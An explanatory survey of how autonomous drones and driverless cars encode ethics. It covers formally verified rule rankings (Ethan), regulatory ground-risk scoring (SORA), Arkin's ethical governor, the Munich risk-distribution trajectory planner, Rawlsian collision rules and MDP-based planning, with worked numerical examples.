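Here *E* is a finite set of principles. A principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false, where φ might be "nobody is harmed". The second part is a total order, so the agent can compare any two principles, although some may tie. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that breaking φ₁ is no worse than breaking φ₂. Every policy also contains a principle that no plan can break, so a plan without violations ranks above all others.

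For an emergency landing, the published order is as follows, with the gravest violation first:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

Between two plans, the agent prefers the one whose gravest violation ranks lower. If these tie, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if the counts also tie, it moves to the next rank down. Ethan records only that a plan may break a principle, whereas a rulebook measures how badly the plan breaks it.

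In one example, a drone is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner returns three plans. The numbers are ranks for this situation, and a higher number is worse.

| Plan | Principles it may break |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
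| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because of the violation at rank 5. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation at rank 3, so the drone lands on the road. An agent that added up the ranks would have preferred the field with people (7) to the field with power lines (10).

The general order is disputable because it ranks the aircraft above property. Under it, a drone should crash through a stranger's greenhouse if that saves the drone, and few people other than the drone's owner would agree with that. The low-fuel example reverses this ranking and puts the aircraft at the bottom.

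### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a scenario in which another aircraft keeps flying towards the drone. The checker covered every order in which the drone's plans could succeed or fail, which took 54 states and less than half a minute for each property. Whenever the agent chose a plan that broke a principle, every other untried plan broke one at least as serious.

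For the emergency landing, they used the checker to test whether the policy leads to the behaviour that the designers wanted. They gave the agent every combination of four landing plans: the field with power lines, the field with people, the public road and an empty field. The checker confirmed, for example, that the drone lands on the road only if no empty field is available. Dennis and Fisher compare this check to validation, and the earlier check of whether the program follows the policy to verification.

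An error in the original Ethan paper shows why the policy itself needs checking, as well as the agent's obedience to it. In one example, a drone's brakes fail on a runway while a crewed aircraft is crossing ahead. The text ranks hitting that aircraft as the gravest violation and damaging the drone as the least grave, so the agent turns left off the runway, risking only the drone and some runway lights. The printed code reverses these ranks. An agent that followed the code would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it obeys its policy would still succeed.

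A case from Dennis and Fisher's own work is a strong argument for checking rules against concrete scenarios, however readable the rules are. They use it to answer people who think that public approval of readable rules makes further checks unnecessary. In the case, a smart home would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that allows a good action to have a bad side effect, but only if the bad effect is not the means to the good one. The designers had given the residents' safety a value of +10 and the use of the lights a value of −1, for the electricity. Because the residents needed the lights to find their way out, a bad effect became the means to a good one, and the software ruled out the evacuation. Each rule and number looked reasonable, and even the designers did not foresee the result.

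The proofs do not cover the labels, however. In the Ethan experiments, the researchers used stand-in planners and wrote the labels by hand. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In this kind of program, a belief is a stored statement that the agent treats as true, with no probability attached. If the planner labels a field as empty when a family is having a picnic there under a tree, the agent may land on them without violating anything the researchers proved. Fisher and colleagues call model checking "garbage-in, garbage-out" for this reason.

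*Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) applies formal methods to a wider set of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules.

### What a label hides

Even a correct label can leave out most of what matters. In an example with invented figures, a failing drone will strike anyone within an area of 10 square metres where it comes down. It can land in the park below or try to reach a field, with a 5% chance of falling on housing on the way.

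| | Land in the park | Try for the field |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre at the site | 2,000 | 20 |
| Chance of falling on housing (4,000 people per square kilometre) | none | 5% |
| People struck, on average | 0.02 | about 0.0022 |
| Label | may hit people | may hit people |

The average for the park is the density multiplied by the area, or 0.002 people per square metre × 10 square metres. For the field, it is

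0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00219

Landing in the park is about nine times as dangerous, but the two plans have identical labels, so Ethan treats them as equally ethical. A fuller set of labels could make the choice worse. If the planner predicts that the drone might also break a roof on the way to the field, it adds the label "may damage property" to that plan. Both plans still have the same label for harm to people, so the agent chooses the park, which breaks fewer principles.

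The area of 10 square metres is realistic. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, include a formula for drones with rotors that fall steeply and hit the ground with less than 12 kilojoules of energy:

A = 2.3 × π × (0.3 + w/2)²

The drone's width in metres is *w*, and 0.3 metres stands for the radius of a person. A drone 1.75 metres wide has a critical area of about 10 square metres.

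A useful planner also has to ignore very small probabilities when it applies the label "may hit people". Almost any landing site could have someone in it, so a planner that counted every possibility would attach the label to every plan, and the gravest principle would no longer help the agent choose. Somebody must decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and the policy does not include that decision.

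### How regulators score ground risk

Aviation regulators already quantify the danger to people below. Their main method for drone flights that need individual approval is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5*, in 2024. The EU adopted it through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), and Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* reports that the June 2026 edition of the agency's collected drone rules includes it. Britain has its own version, and revised guidance applies from 1 October 2026, according to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026).

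SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, to match the danger from crewed aircraft. The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on how many people live or gather below. These are the classes for a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second:

| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
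|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 | 4 |
| Fewer than 500 | 5 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 7 |
| More than 50,000 | 8 |

A tenfold increase in population density adds one class. The operator can lower the class with safety measures, such as flying when fewer people are around or fitting a parachute. If the final class is above 7, the flight needs the stricter certification that applies to larger aircraft. Otherwise, the operator combines this class with a class for the risk of mid-air collision to get a level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.

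The drone in the example shows why. If everyone it strikes dies, and each crash over the park strikes 0.02 people on average, the target allows one crash every 20,000 flight hours. If the average is 0.0022 people, the target allows one crash about every 2,200 hours.

However, SORA classes would make poor labels for emergency landings. EASA tells operators to use the highest population density in the area the drone could reach, including a safety buffer. The route to the field passes over housing with 4,000 people per square kilometre, so it falls into class 6, the same class as the park. The field alone would be in class 4. Using the highest density is sensible when a regulator approves a flight in advance, because nobody knows where the drone will fail, but once it has failed, the probability of reaching each place matters a great deal.

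Some principles have no SORA score. The agency leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment because such damage is hard to quantify and countries differ in how seriously they take it. In Ethan's low-fuel example, damage to critical infrastructure was the most serious concern after harm to people.

### Labels with probabilities

The logic allows labels to carry more information. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the evidence a planner passes to the ethical component could include how certain a harm is, how severe it is and how many people it affects. The simplest way to use this information is to set a threshold. If the planner applies "may hit people" only when a plan would hit more than 0.01 people on average, the park plan gets the label, the field plan doesn't, and the agent tries for the field. With a threshold of 0.001, both plans get the label and tie again.

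The planner could instead sort plans into bands, each covering a tenfold range. The park would fall in the 0.01 to 0.1 band and the field in the 0.001 to 0.01 band, and the policy would rank the higher band as worse. Since the number of bands is finite, a model checker can still try every combination. Bands have the same abrupt cutoffs as rulebook limits, but they would have prevented the mistake in the example.

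A third option is to compare the exact figures. It is easy to prove that a program picks the smaller of two numbers, although the proof needs general reasoning because no checker can try every number. But as with exact probabilities in a rulebook, the lower principles would almost never matter. Dennis and Fisher also warn that numerical optimisation makes decisions harder to explain and verify. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) seeks a middle way using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

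Bands seem the best compromise, and even rough probabilities behind them can improve the decision a great deal. In the example, the field remains the better choice until the chance of falling on housing reaches about 50%, ten times the planner's estimate. The proof would still cover only the choice the planner makes from its figures, so engineers would have to test those figures against real flights.

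### Armed drones and the presumption of civilian status

The idea of a separate ethical component came from military research. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher describe it as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor checks any proposed use of force against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it breaks one of them. The governor can block every use of force, but Ethan must always choose a plan because a failing drone has to come down somewhere.

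Provable rules matter most when a drone can't identify whom it has detected. Under Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. This presumption of civilian status means that a probability just over half isn't enough to justify an attack. A drone that acted on the most likely classification could violate it by attacking someone it rated 60% likely to be a fighter.

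In principle, a governor could apply the presumption by blocking an attack unless the probability that the person is a fighter exceeds a very high threshold. Arkin has argued that machines might follow the rule better than soldiers do, because a machine has no life to protect and so can wait.

Critics object that the law gives no such number. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and "substantial" is a matter of judgement. A person's status can also depend on intentions and context that sensors may not reveal, such as whether the person is trying to surrender. Many critics add that a human should take responsibility for any decision to kill, however accurate the machine is.

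The governor also depends on a calibrated estimate of uncertainty. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate target identification, with measures of uncertainty, would be possible in war, and supplied this information in their test scenarios. If the perception software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, the governor receives a low uncertainty value and the presumption never takes effect. Researchers have started to test perception too. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems, includes a drone that searches for military equipment and reports its location. The drone's software distinguishes the equipment from civilian bystanders, so evaluators can study misidentification.

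International rules are at an early stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 and have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding.

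## The case for distributing risk fairly

Some engineers have the planner directly compare the risk to each person, instead of using labels or ranked rules. In the simplest version, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total risk. But the total can be low even when one person bears nearly all of it, so these engineers also ask which distributions are fair.

Their main argument starts from the car between the cyclist and the lorry. The car's path distributes risk whether or not anyone planned it. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that driverless cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own passengers first. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to favour the trajectory near the cyclist, who isn't a customer. If the planner has to count everyone's risk, engineers and regulators can see how much of it falls on cyclists and change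 that share.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known planner of this kind, which comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). A journal version followed in February 2023. The planner samples trajectories, calculates their risks, and sorts the trajectories into levels of acceptability. It then gives each trajectory in the best available level a penalty score and drives the one with the lowest. It repeats this ten times a second.

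### From predicted positions to risks

The planner looks two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. For each step, a neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of past movement to predict where each nearby road user will be. It returns the most likely position and a two-dimensional bell curve that describes how far off this position might be. The planner places the outline of its own car over the curve, and the share of the curve inside the outline is the collision probability *p* for that step.

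Multiplying *p* by the harm *H* gives the risk at that moment. The planner uses the highest value along the trajectory:

R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) × H(u, t)

The method uses the maximum of the risk values over time instead of their sum, because the values overlap. If the car and a cyclist would collide at 1.2 seconds, they would probably still be touching at 1.3, and a sum would count the crash twice. However, the maximum underestimates the risk because it leaves out any separate danger, such as the chance that a cyclist who doesn't swerve now will swerve a second later.

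The bell curves also spread over places that a road user can't reach, such as the far side of a wall. Geisslinger points out that this leaves too little of the probability on the road itself, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and understated the uncertainty in the first moments. They replaced its predictions with a simple extension of the road user's current speed and turn. Prediction errors affect every later step, so even a perfectly fair formula would distribute the wrong risks.

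### The harm formula

The estimate of harm starts with how abruptly a crash would change a road user's speed. If B collides with A, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one vehicle relative to the other, and the fraction is larger for the lighter vehicle, so its speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a 15,000-kilogram lorry collide head-on at 15 metres per second each, the car's speed changes by about 27 metres per second and the lorry's by less than 3. If the same car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 10 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

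An S-shaped curve converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The Munich team fitted the constants to crash records from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One curve applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer worse injuries at the same Δv. The constant *c_area* depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The result is the probability of an injury rated 3 ("serious") or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale.

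In the raw data, crashes into the driver's side appeared more harmful than crashes into the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often than the passenger's. A planner using these figures would have rated hitting the passenger's side as less harmful, so the team treated the two sides as equal. The formula also leaves out age and sex, as ethics committees demand.

The team chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. This avoids one moral dispute, but it means the formula gives the same score to a broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury, since both are at least serious. The curve also flattens at high speeds. Once the probability of a serious injury reaches 98%, braking that lowers it by 2 percentage points reduces *H* by only 0.02, even if the lower speed would save the person's life.

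### A limit on acceptable risk

Before it compares costs, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, from best to worst:

1. Valid trajectories.
2. Trajectories whose risk exceeds a set limit, the maximum acceptable risk *R*_max.
3. Trajectories that lead to a collision if the others move as predicted.
4. Trajectories that the car physically can't follow.

The planner chooses only from the best level that contains any trajectories. For valid trajectories, it adds up scores for risk, progress and comfort. If none are valid, it scores only risk until valid trajectories are available again.

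The limit therefore works like a hard constraint when the car can meet it, and the planner can still choose a trajectory when it can't. It also avoids a weakness of the thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, which don't reward extra safety below the threshold. The cost function still includes risk, so of two valid trajectories that are equally quick and comfortable, the planner chooses the one with the lower risk cost.

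Geisslinger tested the limit in a simulation with a slow scooter on a country road and a stream of oncoming lorries. Without a limit, the car pulled out to overtake, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the penalty for the danger. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, even though nobody had written a rule about scooters or gaps in oncoming traffic.

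One number can replace many special rules, which is a strong point in favour of the risk view. But this works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. Geisslinger found that a planner that looked one second ahead couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking. Even two seconds seems short on a country road. Two vehicles approaching each other at 20 metres per second each cover 80 metres between them in two seconds, and overtaking often takes longer than that.

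### Total risk, equality and the worst harm

The cost of risk combines three quantities. With *n* road users, they are

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs

J_M = (the largest H)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

The average risk, *J*_B, represents the outcome-based aim of reducing total risk, which the team calls the Bayes principle. The average difference, *J*_E, represents equality. The worst harm, *J*_M, represents the maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever could end up worst off. The planner multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results.

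Geisslinger shows why none of the three principles is enough on its own. A planner that only minimised total risk would choose a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1, to one person (a total of 0.5) over a 50% chance of moderate harm, 0.6, to each of two people (a total of 0.6). One that only considered equality would choose certain, maximal harm to both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because both would be harmed equally. Maximin ignores probability, so it would accept a 10% chance of harm 0.7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of harm 0.8.

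A fourth principle gives less weight to the risk of road users who would be responsible for a collision. The planner works out the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's area, for instance because a cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner assigns that person a responsibility *r* between 0 and 1 and gives their risk less weight. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small *r* however well they drive, because their vehicles create most of the danger in traffic.

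Supporters think it unfair for a careful person to bear the risk that a reckless one creates. They also worry that pedestrians will step out in front of driverless cars once they know the cars always stop. But a car can rarely tell why someone broke a rule. The Munich team itself contrasts a careless pedestrian with one running for their life. A small child who chases a ball into the road is also outside the legal area, and hardly anyone would want the planner to give the child's risk less weight.

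The discount also contained a mathematical problem. In the formula that Geisslinger and colleagues printed in July 2022, it is

w_B × (r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n)

The average risk is divided by the number of road users, *n*, but this discount isn't. With three road users, the two terms together give each person's risk a weight of 1/3 − *r* (times *w*_B). For a cyclist with *r* = 0.5, this is −1/6, so these terms fall as the cyclist's risk rises. This would push the planner toward endangering the cyclist, which the team intended the formula to prevent. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns of this danger and divides the discount by *n* as well. The weight becomes (1 − *r*)/3, which is positive for every *r* below 1.

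### Passing close or swinging wide

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or swing wide towards an oncoming car. The figures below are invented and much higher than those in ordinary traffic. All weights are 1, and no discounts apply. For simplicity, the passenger has a single risk, whereas Geisslinger's planner treats the passenger's risk from each possible collision separately.

| | Passing close | Swinging wide |
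|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Average risk | 0.0040 | 0.0047 |
| Average difference | 0.0060 | 0.0013 |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cost with γ = 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0175 |
| Cost with γ = 30 | 0.0100 | 0.0072 |

Passing close has the lower total risk, 0.012 against 0.014, but most of it falls on the cyclist. Swinging wide is better if the aim is to share risk equally. Passing close is better if the aim is to limit the worst harm, since a crash with the oncoming car would be more severe.

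The exponent γ determines which path the car takes. With an exponent of 20, the worst harm adds 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115, to the cost of swinging wide, and the car passes close. With an exponent of 30, it adds 0.0012, and the car swings wide. The choice changes at an exponent of about 25.

This is awkward because the planner needs the exponent for a technical reason, not a moral one. Harm values such as 0.6 are far larger than risk values such as 0.004, so with an exponent of 1 the worst harm would dominate everything else. Geisslinger chose the exponent to make the three quantities similar in average size. Two engineers who agreed on the weights but scaled the harms slightly differently could build cars that treat this cyclist differently.

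The weights also affect how close the car passes. In later tests, Geisslinger used weights from an online survey: about 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. With these weights and an exponent of 30, the car passes close again.

The mathematical error in the discount could also change the car's path. With equal weights, an exponent of 30 and a cyclist who is half responsible (*r* = 0.5), the corrected formula makes the car swing wide, while the formula from July 2022 makes it pass close.

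### Rawls and the worst-off

The priority for the worst-off comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst case by choosing the arrangement in which the worst-off do best.

Derek Leben, also a philosopher, applied this idea to crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). For each available action, the car estimates every person's probability of survival. It then picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. In *Ethics for Robots*, he proposes that engineers could use the same method for search-and-rescue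 drones.

A rule that makes the lowest chance of survival anyone faces as high as possible is appealing because it gives everyone a reason to accept the car's choice. The worst-placed person can be told truthfully that any other action would have left someone with a chance of survival no better than theirs. Under a rule that minimises total risk, that person's only reason to accept the choice is that it benefits others.

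However, Leben's rule gives very little weight to the number of people at risk. Suppose one action gives one person a 50% chance of survival and a hundred others 51%, while another gives the one person 49% and the hundred others 99%. Leben's rule selects the first action, with about 50 expected deaths instead of about 1.5. Keeling (2018) rejects the algorithm in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and Geisslinger reports the objection that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. People who didn't know which person they would be might well prefer the action with fewer expected deaths, since it gives each of them a much better chance of surviving.

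The Munich planner avoids this extreme by making the worst case one consideration among several. Its worst-case term depends only on how bad a crash would be, whereas Leben's rule is based on each person's overall chance of survival, which also reflects how likely a crash is.

The two versions can disagree, as in the cyclist example. If the risks in the table were chances of dying, the worst-placed person would have a 99.0% chance of survival when the car passes close and 99.4% when it swings wide, so Leben's rule would make the car swing wide. The Munich term favours passing close, because 0.6 is less than 0.8. Leben's version seems closer to Rawls's idea here, since the cyclist is the person in most danger and the Munich term favours the option that is more dangerous for her.

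### 2,000 simulated scenarios

The Munich team tested its planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were dangerous situations built by hand. The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which gave risk no weight.

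With equal weights, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other road users to clearly less. The difference was largest for pedestrians and cyclists. Both planners did better than the standard planner for every group.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The column for people in other vehicles gives the harm to all other road users minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

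| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. The harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51, while the harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much. Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car itself, which leaves out the larger increase for people in other vehicles. Many people would accept that drivers should bear more of the danger than cyclists, but the shift is harder to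 justify if the extra danger falls more on other drivers than on the owner of the driverless car.

The planner that minimised only total risk had the lowest total harm and did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical planner (1.58 against 1.50). Most of the benefit seems to come from counting everybody's risk, with the fairness terms adding little. The worst-harm principle is meant to protect the worst-off, but in this test the planner that followed only that principle did worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner.

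The limit on acceptable risk made a bigger difference than the choice between these mixtures. When Geisslinger added a limit of 10⁻³ to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 14.13. It fell further to 13.32 with 10⁻⁴ and 12.00 with 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 with 10⁻⁶, although a stricter limit should make driving safer or at worst slower. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulated traffic, which follows fixed paths and never reacts, so a car that slows down can be hit from behind by a vehicle that would brake in real life.

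This lack of reaction affects all the results. Because it leaves the driverless car to avoid every crash, the team also had to switch off the discount for responsibility. The total harm in each row adds up to only a few severe crashes, so one more could change the ranking of the closest planners. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary traffic. In a 2023 competition, the winning planners solved only 36% of the CommonRoad scenarios in one phase and 50% in the next.

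The planner's model of uncertainty is also incomplete, because it covers where other road users will go but not whether the car has detected them, classified them correctly or measured their position accurately. It would treat the most likely class for the pale object at the edge of the lane as fact. When the journal version came out, TUM (2023) had tested the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

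### Do the principles fit together?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. They argue, in Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles can directly conflict in certain situations.

Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, and he didn't recommend maximin as a general rule for decisions under uncertainty. The Munich planner applies maximin to the next two seconds, so the worst-placed person in a manoeuvre may be a wealthy, healthy driver who faces almost no other danger that year.

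Equality changes its meaning in a similar way. Most people who care about equal risk want to prevent the same people from bearing the danger repeatedly, but a planner that considers one manoeuvre at a time can't account for repeated exposure. In an invented example, a delivery drone makes 1,000 flights a year, each along one of two routes. One route passes over 100 people and the other over 150, and each flight exposes everyone below it to one unit of risk. If the drone always takes the emptier route, the yearly total is 100,000 units, and 100 people bear 1,000 units each. If it alternates, the total rises to 125,000, but nobody bears more than 500. On any single flight, the people below either route bear one unit each and the emptier route has the lower total, so the case for alternating appears only over the whole year.

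Choosing at random between the routes would have much the same effect. Geisslinger rejected randomness as a principle for the planner because the car would sometimes drive a trajectory that the planner had scored as worse, which would be hard to justify afterwards. That is a good reason when one trajectory is clearly safer, but a weaker one when the total risk is similar and the same people bear more of it every time.

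The conflict between the principles is easier to defend. In his dissertation, submitted two months after the criticism appeared, Geisslinger treats conflict as the reason for combining principles, though he doesn't answer the criticism directly. If total risk and equality always led to the same choice, one of them would be unnecessary. In his simulations, the principles often led to similar trajectories, but in some scenarios the car's planned positions two seconds ahead were more than ten metres apart on average. He adds that engineers try to improve on existing methods, whereas philosophers tend to look for theories without contradictions.

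A weighted sum always produces a choice, which answers the charge that a planner can't contain conflicting principles, but it doesn't show that the choice is right. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of a similar dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress recommend that doctors balance several principles in each case, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' wishes. Bernard Gert and his colleagues object that a list of principles gives no way to resolve conflicts between them. Doctors can at least explain why one principle mattered more for a particular patient, whereas the Munich planner applies the same weights everywhere. The cyclist example shows that the planner's choice can depend on an exponent that has no ethical justification.

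A fair comparison would apply the same test to the alternatives. A ranking also resolves conflicts the same way everywhere, and more crudely. Engineers can publish weights and exponents, test them on thousands of scenarios and change them if the results are unacceptable. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a later book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public must decide whom driverless cars should save in a dilemma.

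### Risk from other people's viewpoint

Even a planner that counts everyone's risk usually calculates it from what its own sensors detect, which Tolksdorf and colleagues consider a mistake. In their example, a driverless car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The driverless car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and may feel in serious danger.

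They say the Munich planner ignores such differences, both in what people know and in how badly a crash would injure them. They are right about knowledge, but the Munich harm formula does estimate different injuries for the two sides of a crash, because it accounts for their masses and whether they are inside a vehicle.

Their own planner calculates two risks for every other road user. One is the risk to the car, given the car's uncertainty about where the other will go. The other is the risk to the other road user, given that person's uncertainty about where the car will go. An egoistic planner minimises the car's risks, an altruistic one minimises the others' risks, and a collective one minimises the average of both:

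J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

Each version also has a cost for straying from the planned route and speed, so that the car has a reason to keep moving.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded traffic on a US highway. No established model can estimate how well other people predict what a car will do, so the researchers set those people's uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They ran every scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others.

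Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the average risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it exposed the car to much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. This supports a modest kind of fairness, in which the car gives its passengers' safety the same weight as everyone else's. Participants in the study by Krügel and his co-author were willing to accept a similar trade-off.

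The change in viewpoint also affected how the car drove. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less sure what it would do, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective car waited. Good human drivers similarly hold back until they are sure that others have noticed them.

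However, the percentages are the planners' own estimates of risk, not counts of injuries, so each planner was scored with the same kind of calculation that guided its choices. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, which matters more here than in the Munich test because one of the main dangers of surprising a driver is that the driver will brake or swerve. A simulation in which nobody reacts can't show whether avoiding surprise prevents crashes.

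It is also debatable whether a planner should distribute risk as other road users see it. If the overtaking car will keep a safe distance, the other driver's uncertainty makes the manoeuvre frightening but doesn't by itself make it dangerous. It is reasonable to count fear, since people have an interest in not being frightened on the road. But a planner that adds fear to the risk of injury may accept a slightly higher chance of hurting an unsuspecting cyclist to avoid scaring a driver. A designer could avoid this by giving fear a separate, smaller weight.

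## The case for planning over uncertain futures

A planner that judges one manoeuvre at a time can miss harm that builds up over many manoeuvres, as when a delivery drone always flies over the same houses. It can also miss harm that an earlier choice makes unavoidable, as when a drone with a weak battery flies past its last safe landing site. Some researchers therefore apply moral requirements to the vehicle's whole policy, the rule that sets its action in every situation it might reach.

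In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) call ethical governors like Arkin's "myopic" because they permit or block the next action without evaluating where a series of permitted actions will lead. The same objection applies to Winfield's consequence engine and, to some extent, to the Munich planner, which looks only two seconds ahead.

### Markov decision processes

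The usual model for longer plans is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions lead to new states with known probabilities. A state describes the situation, such as the vehicle's position, speed and battery level. *T*(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *C* is the cost of that step. If the vehicle acts as well as possible from state *s* onwards, its expected cost is

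V(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [C(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

where the sum covers every state that might come next. Many researchers use rewards and maximise them instead, which comes to the same thing. A planner can solve the equation backwards, starting from the final states.

Suppose a drone with a weak battery is above the last field before a town (all figures invented). Landing there carries a penalty of 10 because the delivery fails. If the drone flies on, there is a 5% chance that its battery will run out over the town a few minutes later, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty for flying on is therefore 50, which is higher than 10, so the drone lands. The planner then uses the penalty of 10 to evaluate earlier choices, such as whether to turn back while the drone can still reach its base.

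"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the vehicle got there. If designers want a drone to spread risk across neighbourhoods over a year, the state has to include the number of past flights over each one. This is possible, but every added quantity multiplies the number of states the planner has to evaluate.

### Slowing down to see better

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the true state is hidden and the planner acts on a belief. After an action *a* and a sensor reading *o*, it updates the belief *b*:

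b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

The sum is the probability of each new state before the reading is taken into account, and *O* is the probability of this reading if that state is the true one. The sign ∝ means the planner scales the results to add up to 1.

Because new sensor readings change the planner's belief, it can calculate the value of another reading before it acts. The pale object at the edge of the lane, for example, has a 15% chance of being a person. The planner might assign a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a person and 20 to braking hard, because of the traffic behind. Slowing down gently adds a penalty of only 1, and the car can then stop comfortably for another 5. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time, so a second reading of "person" or "no person" is right 99% of the time.

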